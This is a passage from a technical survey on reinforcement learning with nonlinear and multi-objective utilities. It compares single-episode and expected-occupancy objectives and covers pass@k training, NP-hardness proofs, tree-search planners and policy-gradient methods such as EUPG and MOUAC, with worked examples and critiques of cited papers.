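This trade-off did not appear on easy puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, which were hard for this model. Training for pass@1 stalled at a pass@1 of 2%, while training for pass@8 reached a pass@1 of 26.7%. Walder and Karkhanis attribute the difference to better exploration during training. Training on several attempts may therefore help even a designer who cares only about single-attempt success, but the benefit comes from how the model learns rather than from what the objective rewards.

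Other set-level objectives go beyond success and failure. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a set's average reward by a measure of how varied its reasoning strategies are, and reports pass@k gains of up to 20% on math tests. The paper requires that the set's expected score cannot be rewritten as a fixed reward for each sample. A sample's contribution can depend on what the other samples are likely to contain, and therefore on the policy itself. In the two-door example, going through A is worth (1 − p) ln 2 to a copy whose partner picks A with probability p.

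### Different models, or one model that remembers its answers

Independent samples waste attempts by repeating the same types of solution. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, note that five independent samples cover five types of solution at most 3.84% of the time, a maximum reached when the model chooses among the types uniformly. Five policies that each produce a different type would cover all five every time.

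They train five policies jointly, as small add-ons to one shared language model, and take one sample from each. The baseline takes five samples from a single policy. The table shows percentages, and pass@1 for the five policies is their average.

| Task | Pass@1, one policy | Pass@1, five policies | Pass@5, one policy | Pass@5, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 93.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 99.7 |
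| Knights and knaves (logic) | 56.8 | 39.8 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 40.9 | 34.6 | 74.2 | 80.3 |
| Math word problems | 52.1 | 56.6 | 85.5 | 90.4 |

Pass@5 improved on all four tasks, while pass@1 fell on three. Extra parameters don't explain the Sudoku result, since a single add-on five times as large still scored 74.2%. On every task, choosing one of the five policies at random for each sample did worse than using each policy once. This matches the theory, because choosing at random is equivalent to drawing every sample from the same mixed policy.

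The size of the gain also depends on the training method. The main results come from a training signal that does not exactly follow the pass@5 gradient. With an unbiased estimate of that gradient, the advantage on Sudoku shrank from 6.1 to 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3.

A single model can also avoid repetition by writing all its answers in one response, where each answer can depend on the earlier ones. This resembles running episodes in sequence, though that comparison is also an interpretation. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model this way and reward it for the number of correct answers in the set. If only one answer is correct, the reward is 1 when the set contains it and 0 otherwise, as in pass@k.

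On a set of programming tasks, independent samples from a model trained to give one answer contained an average of 2.09 distinct programs, of which 0.98 were correct. A model trained to list several answers produced 2.98 distinct programs, of which 1.35 were correct, and used fewer than half as many tokens (units of text). Single-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. On a medical diagnosis task, the model trained to list several answers also found more correct answers per set, but single-answer accuracy fell from 50% to 42%.

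## How hard is it to plan for a single episode?

The best policy for a single episode is deterministic and may need memory. Finding it, which means optimizing J_1, is NP-hard in general, even when the designer knows every transition probability. A planner that searches ahead from the agent's current situation can still do well in practice. With the same knowledge, optimizing J_inf is a standard optimization problem that commercial solvers handle well.

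### The program for J_inf

The trick for J_inf is to optimize over occupancies first and work out the policy afterward. Let d(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, and let p_0(s) be the probability of starting in s. In their paper on online planning, Santos and colleagues solve this problem:

maximize F(d)

subject to d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a, and

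Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ)p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') d(s',a') for every s

The last line is a flow constraint. The left side is the total share of state s, and the right side adds up where that share comes from: episodes that start in s, and moves into s from other states. Summing the constraint over all states shows that the shares add up to 1. Every occupancy that satisfies the constraints belongs to some policy, and that policy can be read off by division:

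π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_{a'} d(s,a')

*AutoQD* (2025), a paper on discovering diverse behaviors, describes the match between policies and occupancies as one-to-one, but two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same occupancy. In those states, the division that recovers the policy from the occupancy is 0/0, so the designer can choose any action.

In the two-door example, let γ = 0.9, and let x and y be the shares of time that the agent spends at the start choosing door A and door B. The constraint for the starting state is x + y = 0.1. The constraint for room A is d(A) = 0.9d(A) + 0.9x, so d(A) = 9x, and likewise d(B) = 9y. If the utility is −d(A)² − d(B)², the best solution is x = y = 0.05. Dividing each by 0.1 gives the policy, which chooses each door with probability 0.5.

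With a finite horizon, the program needs a separate set of shares for each time step, and the resulting policy depends on the current step. In both versions the constraints are linear and the objective is concave, so every local maximum is a global one. For common utilities, a solver can get as close to the maximum as desired in polynomial time. Some utilities reduce the problem to a linear program, which is even easier to solve. For example, if the agent minimizes the largest of several linear costs, the designer can add one unknown z, require z to be at least as large as each cost, and minimize z.

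Optimizing directly over the policy loses this structure. Mutti and colleagues note, following Hazan and colleagues, that J_inf can be concave in the occupancy without being concave in the policy's parameters. For example, if an agent must go right twice to reach a room and goes right with probability q each time, it reaches the room with probability q², which is not concave in q.

### A simple objective on a huge state space

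Planning for J_1 has a linear objective but needs far more states, because each state has to include a record of the episode so far. Santos and colleagues use the running occupancy as this record and call the enlarged problem the occupancy MDP. Its only reward comes after H steps and equals F of the final occupancy, normalized to sum to 1.

The obstacle is the number of possible records. Mutti and colleagues count (SA)^T of them for T steps when the record is the complete history, and they conclude informally that the single-episode problem can't be solved in polynomial time. The size of one construction can't establish that, because a smaller one might also work, and in the undiscounted problem one does, since visit counts are sufficient. An environment with three states has more than 10^47 sequences of states over 100 steps, but only about 177,000 count vectors over the whole episode. A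 computer can work backward through those quickly, because for a fixed number of states the work grows only polynomially with episode length.

### Subset sum

Santos and colleagues prove that planning for J_1 is hard by showing that a planner for it could solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list of non-negative integers add up to exactly a target k. Subset sum is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP.

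Take the integers 3, 5 and 6. The agent passes through three states in a fixed order, one for each integer, and in each state it chooses "include" or "leave out". The utility is

F = −(sum of the included integers − k)²

This is a function of occupancy. Without discounting, the agent spends one third of the episode in each state, so the sum is 3 × [3d(s_0, include) + 5d(s_1, include) + 6d(s_2, include)]. With discounting, later states have smaller shares, and the designer increases their coefficients to compensate. F is concave because it is minus the square of a linear function.

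The eight subsets have sums 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. If k = 11, the best policy leaves out the 3 and scores 0. If k = 10, no subset has the required sum, and the best possible score is −1, from a sum of 9 or 11. Finding the best value of J_1 therefore solves the subset-sum problem, because the answer is yes exactly when that value is 0.

J_inf is easy to maximize for the same environment and utility. Suppose k = 10 and the agent includes each integer with probability 10/14. The expected sum is then 10, so J_inf = 0, the highest possible value. But no episode has a sum of 10, and the sum varies so much that the policy's J_1 is −14.3. Under J_inf, the agent can include five sevenths of each integer on average, but J_1 is calculated from single episodes, in which each integer is either included or left out. Many hard integer problems become easy in the same way when fractions are allowed.

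The environment is deterministic and the agent visits each decision state once, so the best policy is three fixed choices. Memory plays no part in the difficulty, because this policy is easy to store and follow, but it is hard to find when the list of integers is long.

Santos and colleagues describe the utility as strictly concave (they call the cost strictly convex), but it isn't, because it stays constant when the occupancy changes without changing the sum. The result still extends to strictly concave utilities. Suppose the episode ends after the last decision. Each state's share always goes to a single action, so subtracting the sum of squared shares from the utility lowers every episode's score by the same amount. The new utility is strictly concave and ranks the policies in the same order.

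### How much the hardness result rules out

Subset sum is only weakly NP-hard, meaning that it is difficult only when the integers are very large. For small integers, an algorithm can go through the list while tracking which totals are reachable. In the example, it tracks at most the 15 totals from 0 to 14. In multi-objective terms, the running total is the accrued reward, and an agent that remembers it can plan on a much smaller state space than one that remembers its whole occupancy. So the reduction does not rule out that J_1 is easy to optimize whenever the utility involves only small numbers.

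Maximizing the entropy of an agent's state occupancy over a single episode is NP-hard, even when the problem involves no large numbers. Suppose the agent has S steps to explore a building with S rooms connected by one-way doors. Its occupancy entropy is ln S if it visits every room exactly once, and lower otherwise. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard. Any other route has entropy at most ln S − (2 ln 2)/S, which it reaches by missing one room and visiting another twice. A planner with a guaranteed error below (2 ln 2)/S could therefore decide whether a perfect route exists, so approximating the maximum that closely is also NP-hard.

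Both constructions need more states as the problem grows, so neither contradicts the polynomial-time method for a fixed number of states. They are also worst cases, and other cases can be easier. For example, many buildings have an obvious route through all the rooms.

### An earlier proof

Mutti and colleagues had already stated in 2023 that the single-episode problem is NP-hard. Their proof uses partially observable processes, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. They treat the complete history as the hidden state and the current state as the observation.

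The statement is true, but the proof does not establish it. The sketch in the main text shows that an algorithm for these partially observable processes would solve the single-episode problem. A hardness proof must show the reverse, that an algorithm for the single-episode problem would solve a problem already known to be hard.

The appendix argues in the right direction but has two gaps. First, it averages the actions of the best history-dependent policy over histories to get a memoryless policy, and treats the result as the best memoryless policy, which it may not be. In the version of Kim and colleagues' example where the first reward is random, the best policy with memory takes the balanced action half the time and the third action half the time. A memoryless agent that randomizes equally between those two actions scores 2.861, but one that always takes the balanced action scores 2.975.

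The other gap is the size of the construction. The proof starts from 3SAT, an NP-hard logic problem, and adds hidden states until there are n^(mn) for n variables and m clauses. Ten of each gives 10^100 states, and the number grows too fast for the construction to be written down in polynomial time. The subset-sum argument avoids both gaps. If discounting is removed, it also covers the finite-horizon setting of the 2023 paper.

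### Searching ahead

A designer can avoid computing the whole policy by planning only for situations that the agent actually reaches. Mutti and colleagues suggested doing this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, and Santos and colleagues carried it out for discounted problems. At each real step, the planner starts from the agent's current state and running occupancy and builds a tree of possible futures. It repeats four operations many times:

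1. Selection: move down the tree from the current situation. Where the agent has a choice, pick an action that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried. Where chance decides, sample the next state from a simulator. Update the running occupancy along the way.
2. Expansion: on reaching a situation with an untried action, add that action to the tree.
3. Simulation: continue to step H with a simple policy, such as random actions.
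4. Backpropagation: apply the utility to the occupancy of the complete run, including the real steps already taken, and use the score to update the average for every action on the path.

The agent then takes the action with the best results, observes the next state, and the planner starts again from there.

The usual rule for selection adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's average score:

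average score + C × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, and C is often √2. Suppose the three-room agent has gone center, left, center, and the search has tried going right seven times and left three times. With entropy divided by ln 3 so that scores lie between 0 and 1, going right always scores 0.946 and going left 0.631. After the bonus, the figures are 1.76 and 1.87, so the search tries left again. As it gathers more evidence, it spends a growing share of its iterations on the better action.

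An endless run has to stop somewhere in simulation. Cutting it off after H steps removes a share γ^H of the discounted time and scales up the rest, which changes the occupancy by at most 2γ^H in total. For a utility with Lipschitz constant L, this changes any policy's J_1 by at most 2Lγ^H. Santos and colleagues conclude that a policy's loss in the endless problem is at most its loss in the shortened problem plus

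8Lγ^H

A bound of 4Lγ^H is enough, because we compare only two policies, the planner's and the best one, and the cutoff changes each policy's value by at most 2Lγ^H. Santos and colleagues use L = 4 for the squared distance to an expert, so with γ = 0.9 and H = 100 even the larger bound is below 0.001. The formula doesn't cover entropy, which has no finite L when some shares can be zero, but the cutoff error for entropy still shrinks toward zero at a rate of roughly Hγ^H.

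In the shortened problem, the search converges to the best action as the number of iterations goes to infinity. Santos and colleagues also cite results showing that the average loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of expansions. Both guarantees are consistent with NP-hardness because, as Santos and colleagues acknowledge, the number of iterations needed for a good answer can still grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

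### What 4,000 iterations achieve

In the experiments, the planner ran 4,000 iterations before every real step. FrozenLake has four actions, which gives 4,096 possible sequences of six actions, so the search can't try every plan even six steps ahead. But with γ = 0.9, the next six steps carry 47% of the remaining weight, and the planner searches again after each step.

Santos and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.43 for the planner's average cost in exploration on FrozenLake, below the J_inf policy's 0.48.

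In the Taxi exploration task, the planner's cost of 0.59 is only slightly below the J_inf policy's 0.63, but it is about as low as the cost can go. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so there are 3,000 state-action pairs and the maximum entropy is ln 3,000, or 8.01 nats. With γ = 0.9, a run that never repeats a pair has occupancy shares of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, whose entropy is 3.25 nats. Repeating a pair merges two shares and lowers the entropy, so no run can exceed 3.25. If the rescaled cost is 1 minus the fraction of maximum entropy achieved, the lowest possible cost is 1 − 3.25/8.01 = 0.594. The planner therefore found a nearly optimal solution to a problem that is NP-hard in general, probably because avoiding repetition for a few dozen steps is easy in Taxi.

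The J_inf policy and the planner use different amounts of computation in this comparison. The J_inf policy is a fixed table that the designer computes once. For one episode of 200 steps, the planner simulates about 80 million steps if every iteration runs to the end. Each experimental setting took less than an hour on a cluster. The planner also needs a simulator. Its running occupancy has one entry for every state-action pair, which Santos and colleagues name as a limitation for large environments.

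In their 2026 paper, Santos and colleagues extend the method to designers who dislike risk. Their example is a robot that can explore a third room only by making a crossing that might disable it. A risk-neutral agent might try the crossing, while a sufficiently risk-averse one keeps alternating between the two safe rooms. They measure risk with the entropic risk measure, which in terms of utility means maximizing

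−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βF(d_1))]

A larger β means more aversion to risk, and the expression approaches J_1 as β approaches zero. Because the logarithm is increasing, the best policy is the same as for an ordinary single-trial objective with utility −exp(−βF(d)). This utility is still concave, so the planner can keep the same tree and change only the final reward.

### Tree search for several objectives

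Tree search for ESR came before the method for occupancies. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) uses the same four operations, but its planner tracks the accrued reward instead of the running occupancy. At the end of each simulated run, the planner adds the rewards already collected in the real episode to the simulated future rewards and applies the utility to the total.

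A planner must add past and future rewards before applying the utility, because when the utility is nonlinear, the utility of the total is not the sum of the separate utilities. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an investment banker whose bonus depends on the year's total profit. After a large loss, only a risky strategy can still earn the bonus, but a planner that considers only future profit can't account for this.

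Their tree branches on the agent's reward as well as its observation. This matters when rewards are random, as in the fishing problem, where an attempt may or may not catch a fish. For Taxi, an occupancy planner must track 3,000 numbers, while an ESR planner with two objectives tracks two.

Hayes and colleagues propose two versions. The first selects actions with the bonus rule above. The second uses bootstrap Thompson sampling, which represents uncertainty by keeping several estimates for each action. After a simulated run, the planner flips a coin for each estimate of the actions on the path and updates only those whose coin lands heads, so the estimates differ more when evidence is scarce. To select an action, it draws one estimate at random for each action and takes the action whose drawn estimate is highest. Keeping more estimates leads to more exploration but requires more computation.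 Both versions outperformed the earlier state of the art for ESR. Hayes and colleagues expected the second to explore better because Thompson sampling often outperforms the bonus rule in simpler problems.

ESR is J_1 in other notation, so this work already contained the main idea of tree search for a single episode. Santos and colleagues added the running occupancy for goals such as exploration, and guarantees for endless discounted runs.

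### When the environment is unknown

So far the designer has known the transition probabilities or had a simulator. Mutti and colleagues also ask how much an agent loses while it learns an unknown environment over K episodes. They measure this by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy:

R(K) = Σ_k [J_1(π*) − J_1(π_k)]

where π_k is the policy in episode k and π* is here the best policy for J_1. They show that regret can grow in proportion to √K, so the average loss per episode falls as 1/√K. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same rate.

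One of the result's two assumptions is a planning oracle that returns the best single-episode policy for any environment it receives. This assumes that the NP-hard part is already solved. In the subset-sum example, the environment is fully known, so there is nothing to learn and the oracle solves the whole problem.

The other assumption is linear realizability: the utility of an episode is a weighted sum of known features of its history, with unknown weights. The features can be nonlinear, so this doesn't turn the problem back into one with an ordinary reward. With w features and a bound B on the size of the weight vector, the regret is at most of order

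w^(7/2) B^(3/2) T² S √(AK)

If the designer already knows F, as is usual in convex reinforcement learning, F can be the only feature, and the bound becomes T² S √(AK). The best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning is √(TSAK). With ten states and ten steps, the single-episode bound is 100 times larger, so guaranteeing the same average loss takes 10,000 times as many episodes. Mutti and colleagues leave open whether the extra factors are necessary.

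The algorithm comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who in 2021 modified UCBVI, a 2017 method by Azar and colleagues, to learn from feedback on whole histories. It estimates the transition probabilities and the utility from past episodes, makes the estimates optimistic so that the agent explores, and uses the oracle to find the best policy. In Chatterji and colleagues' setting, the agent receives yes-or-no feedback at the end of each episode. The probability of a yes is given by a logistic function, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. Mutti and colleagues pass each episode's utility through the same function so that they can apply Chatterji and colleagues' theorem.

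That step may not hold when F has to be learned, because maximizing the average of a transformed score can favor a different policy. An even chance of scoring 0 or 3 has a higher average than a certain 1.4, but after the logistic transformation the certain score has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.73. If F is known, the agent doesn't need this feedback and only has to learn the transition probabilities. It has S × A distributions to estimate, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the running record of the episode follows a known rule. Planning, unlike learning, has to deal with every possible record, so the single-episode problem can be computationally hard and still require only a moderate amount of data.

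## Which objective do learning algorithms actually optimize?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms run the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimate which changes would improve it, and adjust it slightly, without planning with a known model or searching ahead. Which objective they maximize depends on where the code applies the utility, and the three versions may differ by only a line or two. Applying the utility to each episode and averaging the results leads to J_1. Applying it to the pooled n episodes of a batch leads to J_n, and applying it to an accurate estimate of the average occupancy leads to J_inf.

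### Three gradients from one batch

Policy-gradient methods describe the policy by a list of parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, and move θ in the direction that raises the objective fastest. For episode i, let

g_i = Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | what the agent knows at step t)

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. A small step along g_i makes the actions of episode i more likely. An episode's probability is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which do not. Its derivative is therefore the probability itself times g_i, and for any quantity X that the episode determines,

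∇E[X] = E[X g_i]

Write d^i for the occupancy of episode i. The estimators for a batch of n episodes are then:

- J_1: (1/n) Σ_i F(d^i) g_i
- J_n: F(d_n) Σ_i g_i
- J_inf: (1/n) Σ_i [Σ_s r(s) d^i(s)] g_i, where r(s) is the derivative of F with respect to d(s), taken at d^pi

The estimators for J_1 and J_n are unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any utility, even one that has no derivative. Under J_n, all episodes in a batch follow the same policy, and none can respond to what happens in the others. The batch size n is also part of the objective, so raising it from 10 to 100 to reduce noise replaces J_10 with J_100. Under J_1, the same change gives a more precise gradient of the same objective.

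The estimator for J_inf comes from the chain rule. Near the current policy, F is approximately linear in occupancy, so its slopes r(s) act as an ordinary reward. But r depends on d^pi, which the algorithm has to estimate. The obvious plug-in method replaces d^pi with d_n.

In the two-door example with entropy as the utility, suppose the agent picks door A with probability p = 0.9. The table shows average gradients with respect to p. A negative gradient makes the agent pick A less often after the update.

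| Episodes in the batch | Gradient of J_n | Plug-in estimate for J_inf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.109 | −0.555 |
| 10 | −2.158 | −1.670 |
| No limit | −2.197 | −2.197 |

The true gradient of J_inf is −2.197, so the plug-in estimate is too small. With finite batches of two or more episodes, it doesn't match the gradient of J_n either. The bias arises because each episode helps determine its own reward. When the agent takes the rare door B, that visit makes B look more common in the batch and therefore less valuable.

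Estimating the occupancy from a separate batch removes this effect. With the utility −Σ d(s)², the estimate is then unbiased because the slopes are linear in d. With entropy, some bias remains because r(s) = −ln d(s) − 1 is not linear in d. r(s) is also infinite for any state missing from the separate batch, so the designer has to smooth the estimated occupancy.

### Following a reward that keeps changing

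In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) argue that common actor-critic methods can maximize J_inf with little change. An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic that predicts how well the policy will do. Popular versions already take small steps, so the only change needed is to recompute the reward r(s) after each step. Their policies depend only on the current state, but this restriction does not lower the maximum achievable J_inf.

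The steps have to be small because the reward changes with the policy. At p = 0.9, door A has a reward of −0.895 and door B has a reward of 1.303. An algorithm that fully optimized this reward would always take B, which would make A the better door. With small steps, p moves toward 1/2, where both doors have a reward of −0.307.

Q-learning estimates the future return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. It cannot stay at this point because both doors have the same value there, which makes always taking A look as good as tossing the coin. Milosevic and Scherf trace the problem to the Bellman optimality equation, whose solution is not the best policy for the nonlinear objective.

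Other work differs mainly in how it obtains the gradient. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) expresses the gradient as the solution of a saddle-point problem, which maximizes over some variables while minimizing over others, and estimates it from sampled runs. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits a parametric model of the occupancy by maximum likelihood, so it doesn't need a table with an entry for every state. Both optimize J_inf, for which memory doesn't improve the best achievable value.

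For SER, Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) apply the chain rule to the average return vector:

∇u(E[R]) = Σ_k (∂u/∂R_k) ∇E[R_k]

They train one critic for each objective k. The critics predict ordinary rewards, which don't change when the slopes of u change. The slopes still come from an estimated average, so the plug-in problem remains.

### Expected Utility Policy Gradient

Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), the 2018 method for ESR, uses the J_1 estimator with the utility of the return vector in place of F(d_1). Roijers and colleagues split each return at step τ into the accrued reward R⁻ and the future reward R⁺. The method works as follows:

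1. Run an episode. At each step, the network receives the current state, the time step and the accrued reward R⁻, and gives a probability for each action.
2. After the episode, compute R⁻ and R⁺ for every step.
3. Apply the utility to the sum R⁻ + R⁺.
4. Change the network to reduce the loss −Σ_τ u(R⁻ + R⁺) log π(a_τ | s_τ, R⁻, τ).
5. Discard the episode and run a new one with the updated policy.

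(The update rule in the paper adds the gradient of the loss, but it should subtract it.)

Past reward is both an input to the network and part of the loss. It is an input because the best action depends on it. With five steps left at the river, an agent with two fish should leave for the woods, where it can still gather the four pieces of wood it needs, but an agent with no fish should keep fishing for another step or two. The loss includes past reward because the utility applies to the total, as in tree search for ESR. For an agent in the woods with plenty of fish, a loss based on u(R⁺) gives a weight of 0 to every plan that doesn't return to the river, since those plans bring no more fish.

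Roijers and colleagues tested the two uses of accrued reward separately by removing one or both. In the fishing problem, agents that received the accrued reward as an input did much better than those that did not. Agents learned slightly faster at first when accrued reward was left out of the utility, but their performance soon leveled off and the full method slowly overtook them.

In a random problem with 100 states and four objectives, the results were reversed. Including past reward in the utility was essential, while giving it to the network made little difference to the final result and slightly slowed learning. Roijers and colleagues point out that the agent in this problem can get from any state to any other and that the rewards are highly random. An agent whose network doesn't receive past reward still optimizes ESR, but only among policies that ignore past reward.

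The MORL-Baselines software library includes EUPG with both uses of past reward. Its default discount factor is 0.99, so a designer whose utility depends on undiscounted totals should set it to 1.

### Critics for ESR

R⁻ + R⁺ is the complete return at every step, so EUPG gives all actions in an episode the same weight, whether they helped or not. The gradient is correct on average but noisy. A critic can reduce the noise by predicting the expected utility before each action is chosen.

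An ordinary critic predicts the average future return, which is not enough for ESR. Suppose an agent has four pieces of wood and will collect either no fish or four fish in the remaining time, with equal probability. The average is two fish, which would give a utility of 2. But the actual utility will be either 0 or 2, for an average of 1. A program that applies the utility function to this critic's output therefore averages over future outcomes before computing utility, even if it adds the accrued reward correctly.

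MOCAC, which Reymond and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future returns. In *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) explain that the critic assigns a probability to each point on a grid of possible return vectors. MOCAC adds the accrued reward to each point, applies the utility, and averages the results. If this expected utility rises after an action, MOCAC makes that action more likely. With 11 values per objective, the grid has 121 points for two objectives and 14,641 for four.

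Peng and colleagues avoid the grid with MOUAC, which trains a critic to predict the expected final utility directly from the current state and accrued reward. They justify this by treating the state and accrued reward together as an enlarged state, which turns J_1 into an ordinary problem where the Bellman equation holds again.

MOUAC judges an action by averaging the critic's predictions over all later steps of the episode. If the critic were exact, each prediction would be correct on average, because the agent receives no reward until the end. While the critic is still learning, its predictions introduce some bias but reduce noise. MOUAC outperformed EUPG and MOCAC in the fishing problem and in LadderWorld. In LadderWorld, an agent moves along two parallel rails, earns rewards for a different objective on each, and is penalized for crossing between them.

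Value-based methods can also work for ESR because the Bellman equation holds on the enlarged states. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain derive a form of the equation that uses the time and the accrued reward. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) build value-based algorithms for ESR on distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts distributions instead of averages, as MOCAC's critic does.

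Reward shaping, a common technique that adds small bonuses to guide the agent's learning, needs care with any nonlinear utility. Under standard conditions, the bonuses don't change which policy has the highest expected return. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this guarantee can fail when a nonlinear utility is applied to the combined reward, and suggests keeping the shaping reward as a separate objective. Even a bonus that adds the same total to every episode can change the best action, as the head start of (2, 0) does in Kim and colleagues' example.

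### Why greedy choices fail under SER

SER has no such enlarged problem, because the best action in one state can depend on what happens in episodes that never reach that state. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies this with Space Traders, a problem Vamplew and colleagues introduced in 2022. The agent delivers a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It chooses among three routes on each leg, and a failure ends the episode.

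| Route | Chance of success | Average time from A | Average time from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The goal is to minimize average time while completing at least 88% of missions on average. Only three of the nine deterministic policies complete enough missions. Taking the direct route out and the indirect route back succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. The reverse also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units, and taking the indirect route both ways always succeeds but takes 22.

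The baseline is a version of Q-learning that keeps a separate estimate for each objective. It also tracks the expected reward so far, which earlier work had found necessary when rewards are random. At planet B, the agent takes the direct route because it succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the indirect one. But if the agent also takes the direct route from A, a tenth of all missions fail before reaching B, and only 81% succeed overall. The agent can't observe those failures at B, because it never reaches B in the episodes where they happen. Since it always takes the direct route back, it can meet the threshold only by taking the indirect route out, and the resulting policy takes 19.9.

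The best deterministic policy therefore takes a route from B that would not be best if the trip started there. Haviv had found the same violation of Bellman's principle in problems with constraints on expected frequencies.

### What Ding and colleagues tried

Ding and colleagues ran each method 20 times, with 20,000 training episodes per run, and counted how often the final policy was the best deterministic one. The baseline found that policy in one run, settled on the reverse order in 13, and settled on a policy that misses the threshold in two.

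The last result comes from noise in the estimates. The threshold is sharp, so a small error can make a bad policy look acceptable. In one run with a different method, the estimate for the policy of going direct both ways, which succeeds 81% of the time, twice rose above the threshold after a lucky streak. To remove the noise, Ding and colleagues gradually reduced to zero the learning rate, which is the weight given to each new experience. All 20 baseline runs then ended with the reverse order, so the baseline's single success was due to noise.

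They tried three remedies:

- **Penalizing failure.** A failed leg now scores −1 on the success objective instead of 0, and the threshold moves to match. After a direct flight to B, the expected reward so far is −0.1, which tells the agent about the failures it can't see. Adding one more state between the direct route's departure from A and its possible failure was enough to defeat this remedy.
- **Global statistics.** The agent estimates how often it reaches each state and what it earns in episodes that miss that state, then judges actions by the average over all episodes. This failed when the time costs of the two legs were exchanged, which makes going out indirect and back direct the best deterministic policy.
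- **Whole policies as options.** The agent chooses one of the nine policies at the start and commits to it, so it makes no decision at B.

| Method | Successful runs of 20 | With decaying learning rate | On the altered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | not tested |
| Penalizing failure | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Global statistics | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Whole policies | 14 | 20 | not reported |

The global statistics were wrong because they included exploratory episodes. Suppose exploration makes the agent miss B in 5% of training episodes. The direct route from B then appears to succeed in only 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of missions, below the threshold, although an agent that always takes the indirect route out would reach B every time and succeed in 90%. Ding and colleagues report that collecting separate statistics from the greedy policy alone did not help. *Addressing the issue of stochastic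 environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) describes that version in detail.

Choosing among whole policies avoids the problem at B, but the number of policies grows too fast for this to be practical. A problem with ten states and three actions in each has 59,049 deterministic policies.

All of these experiments look for a deterministic policy, but under SER a randomized one can be better. Suppose the agent teleports from A with probability 0.8, otherwise takes the indirect route, and always returns indirectly. Its success rate is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 = 88%, and its average time is 0.8 × 0.85 × 10 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for the best deterministic policy. Success and time are linear in expected occupancy, so a designer who knows the probabilities can find this policy with a linear program.

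Ding and colleagues recommend policy gradient methods as the next step because these methods adjust the policy as a whole. But they note that these methods usually produce randomized policies, which some applications can't use.

### Learning what to remember

EUPG and its successors give the agent the accrued reward as a fixed record of the past. For occupancy goals, the record is a table of visit counts, which can be very large. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent learn what to remember. Its method, ASMPG, uses one network to update a small memory state from its previous value, the last action and the new observation, and another to choose an action from the memory state alone. The gradient treats each memory update like an action, so training reinforces updates that lead to higher reward.

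ASMPG allows rewards that depend on the whole history, so it optimizes J_1 if the only reward is F(d_1), given at the end of the episode. Kar and colleagues did not test it on such utilities. In the three rooms, two memory values would be enough.

Kar and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks toward zero as training continues, but a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose the three-room agent updates its memory at random and its last move ignores the memory. Changing only the update has no effect because the last move doesn't use the memory, and changing only the last move has no effect because the memory contains no information. The gradient is therefore zero, and J_1 stays at 0.866 instead of 1.040. Training with random initial weights is unlikely to start at exactly this point, but it can be slow nearby.

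In experiments, ASMPG did better than two methods that train the memory to predict future observations. The five tasks included mazes where different places look alike and a pole-balancing task where the agent sees only velocities. The learning curves fluctuated in some tasks, which Kar and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients. They leave a critic for future work, since in general it would need complete histories as input. For J_1, a critic would need only the current state and the visit counts.

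### Training before the utility is known

In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) do most of the training before anyone specifies a utility. Their method builds on forward-backward representations, which use recorded data to learn a family of policies and a prediction of each policy's occupancy. Each policy is labeled by a short vector z. Given a reward, the original forward-backward method computes the z of a policy that is optimal for that reward.

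These policies can all be deterministic. For any reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, but maximizing J_inf can require a randomized one. In a one-state example from Bagatella and colleagues, as in the two-doors example, the optimal policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the original family may not contain that policy.

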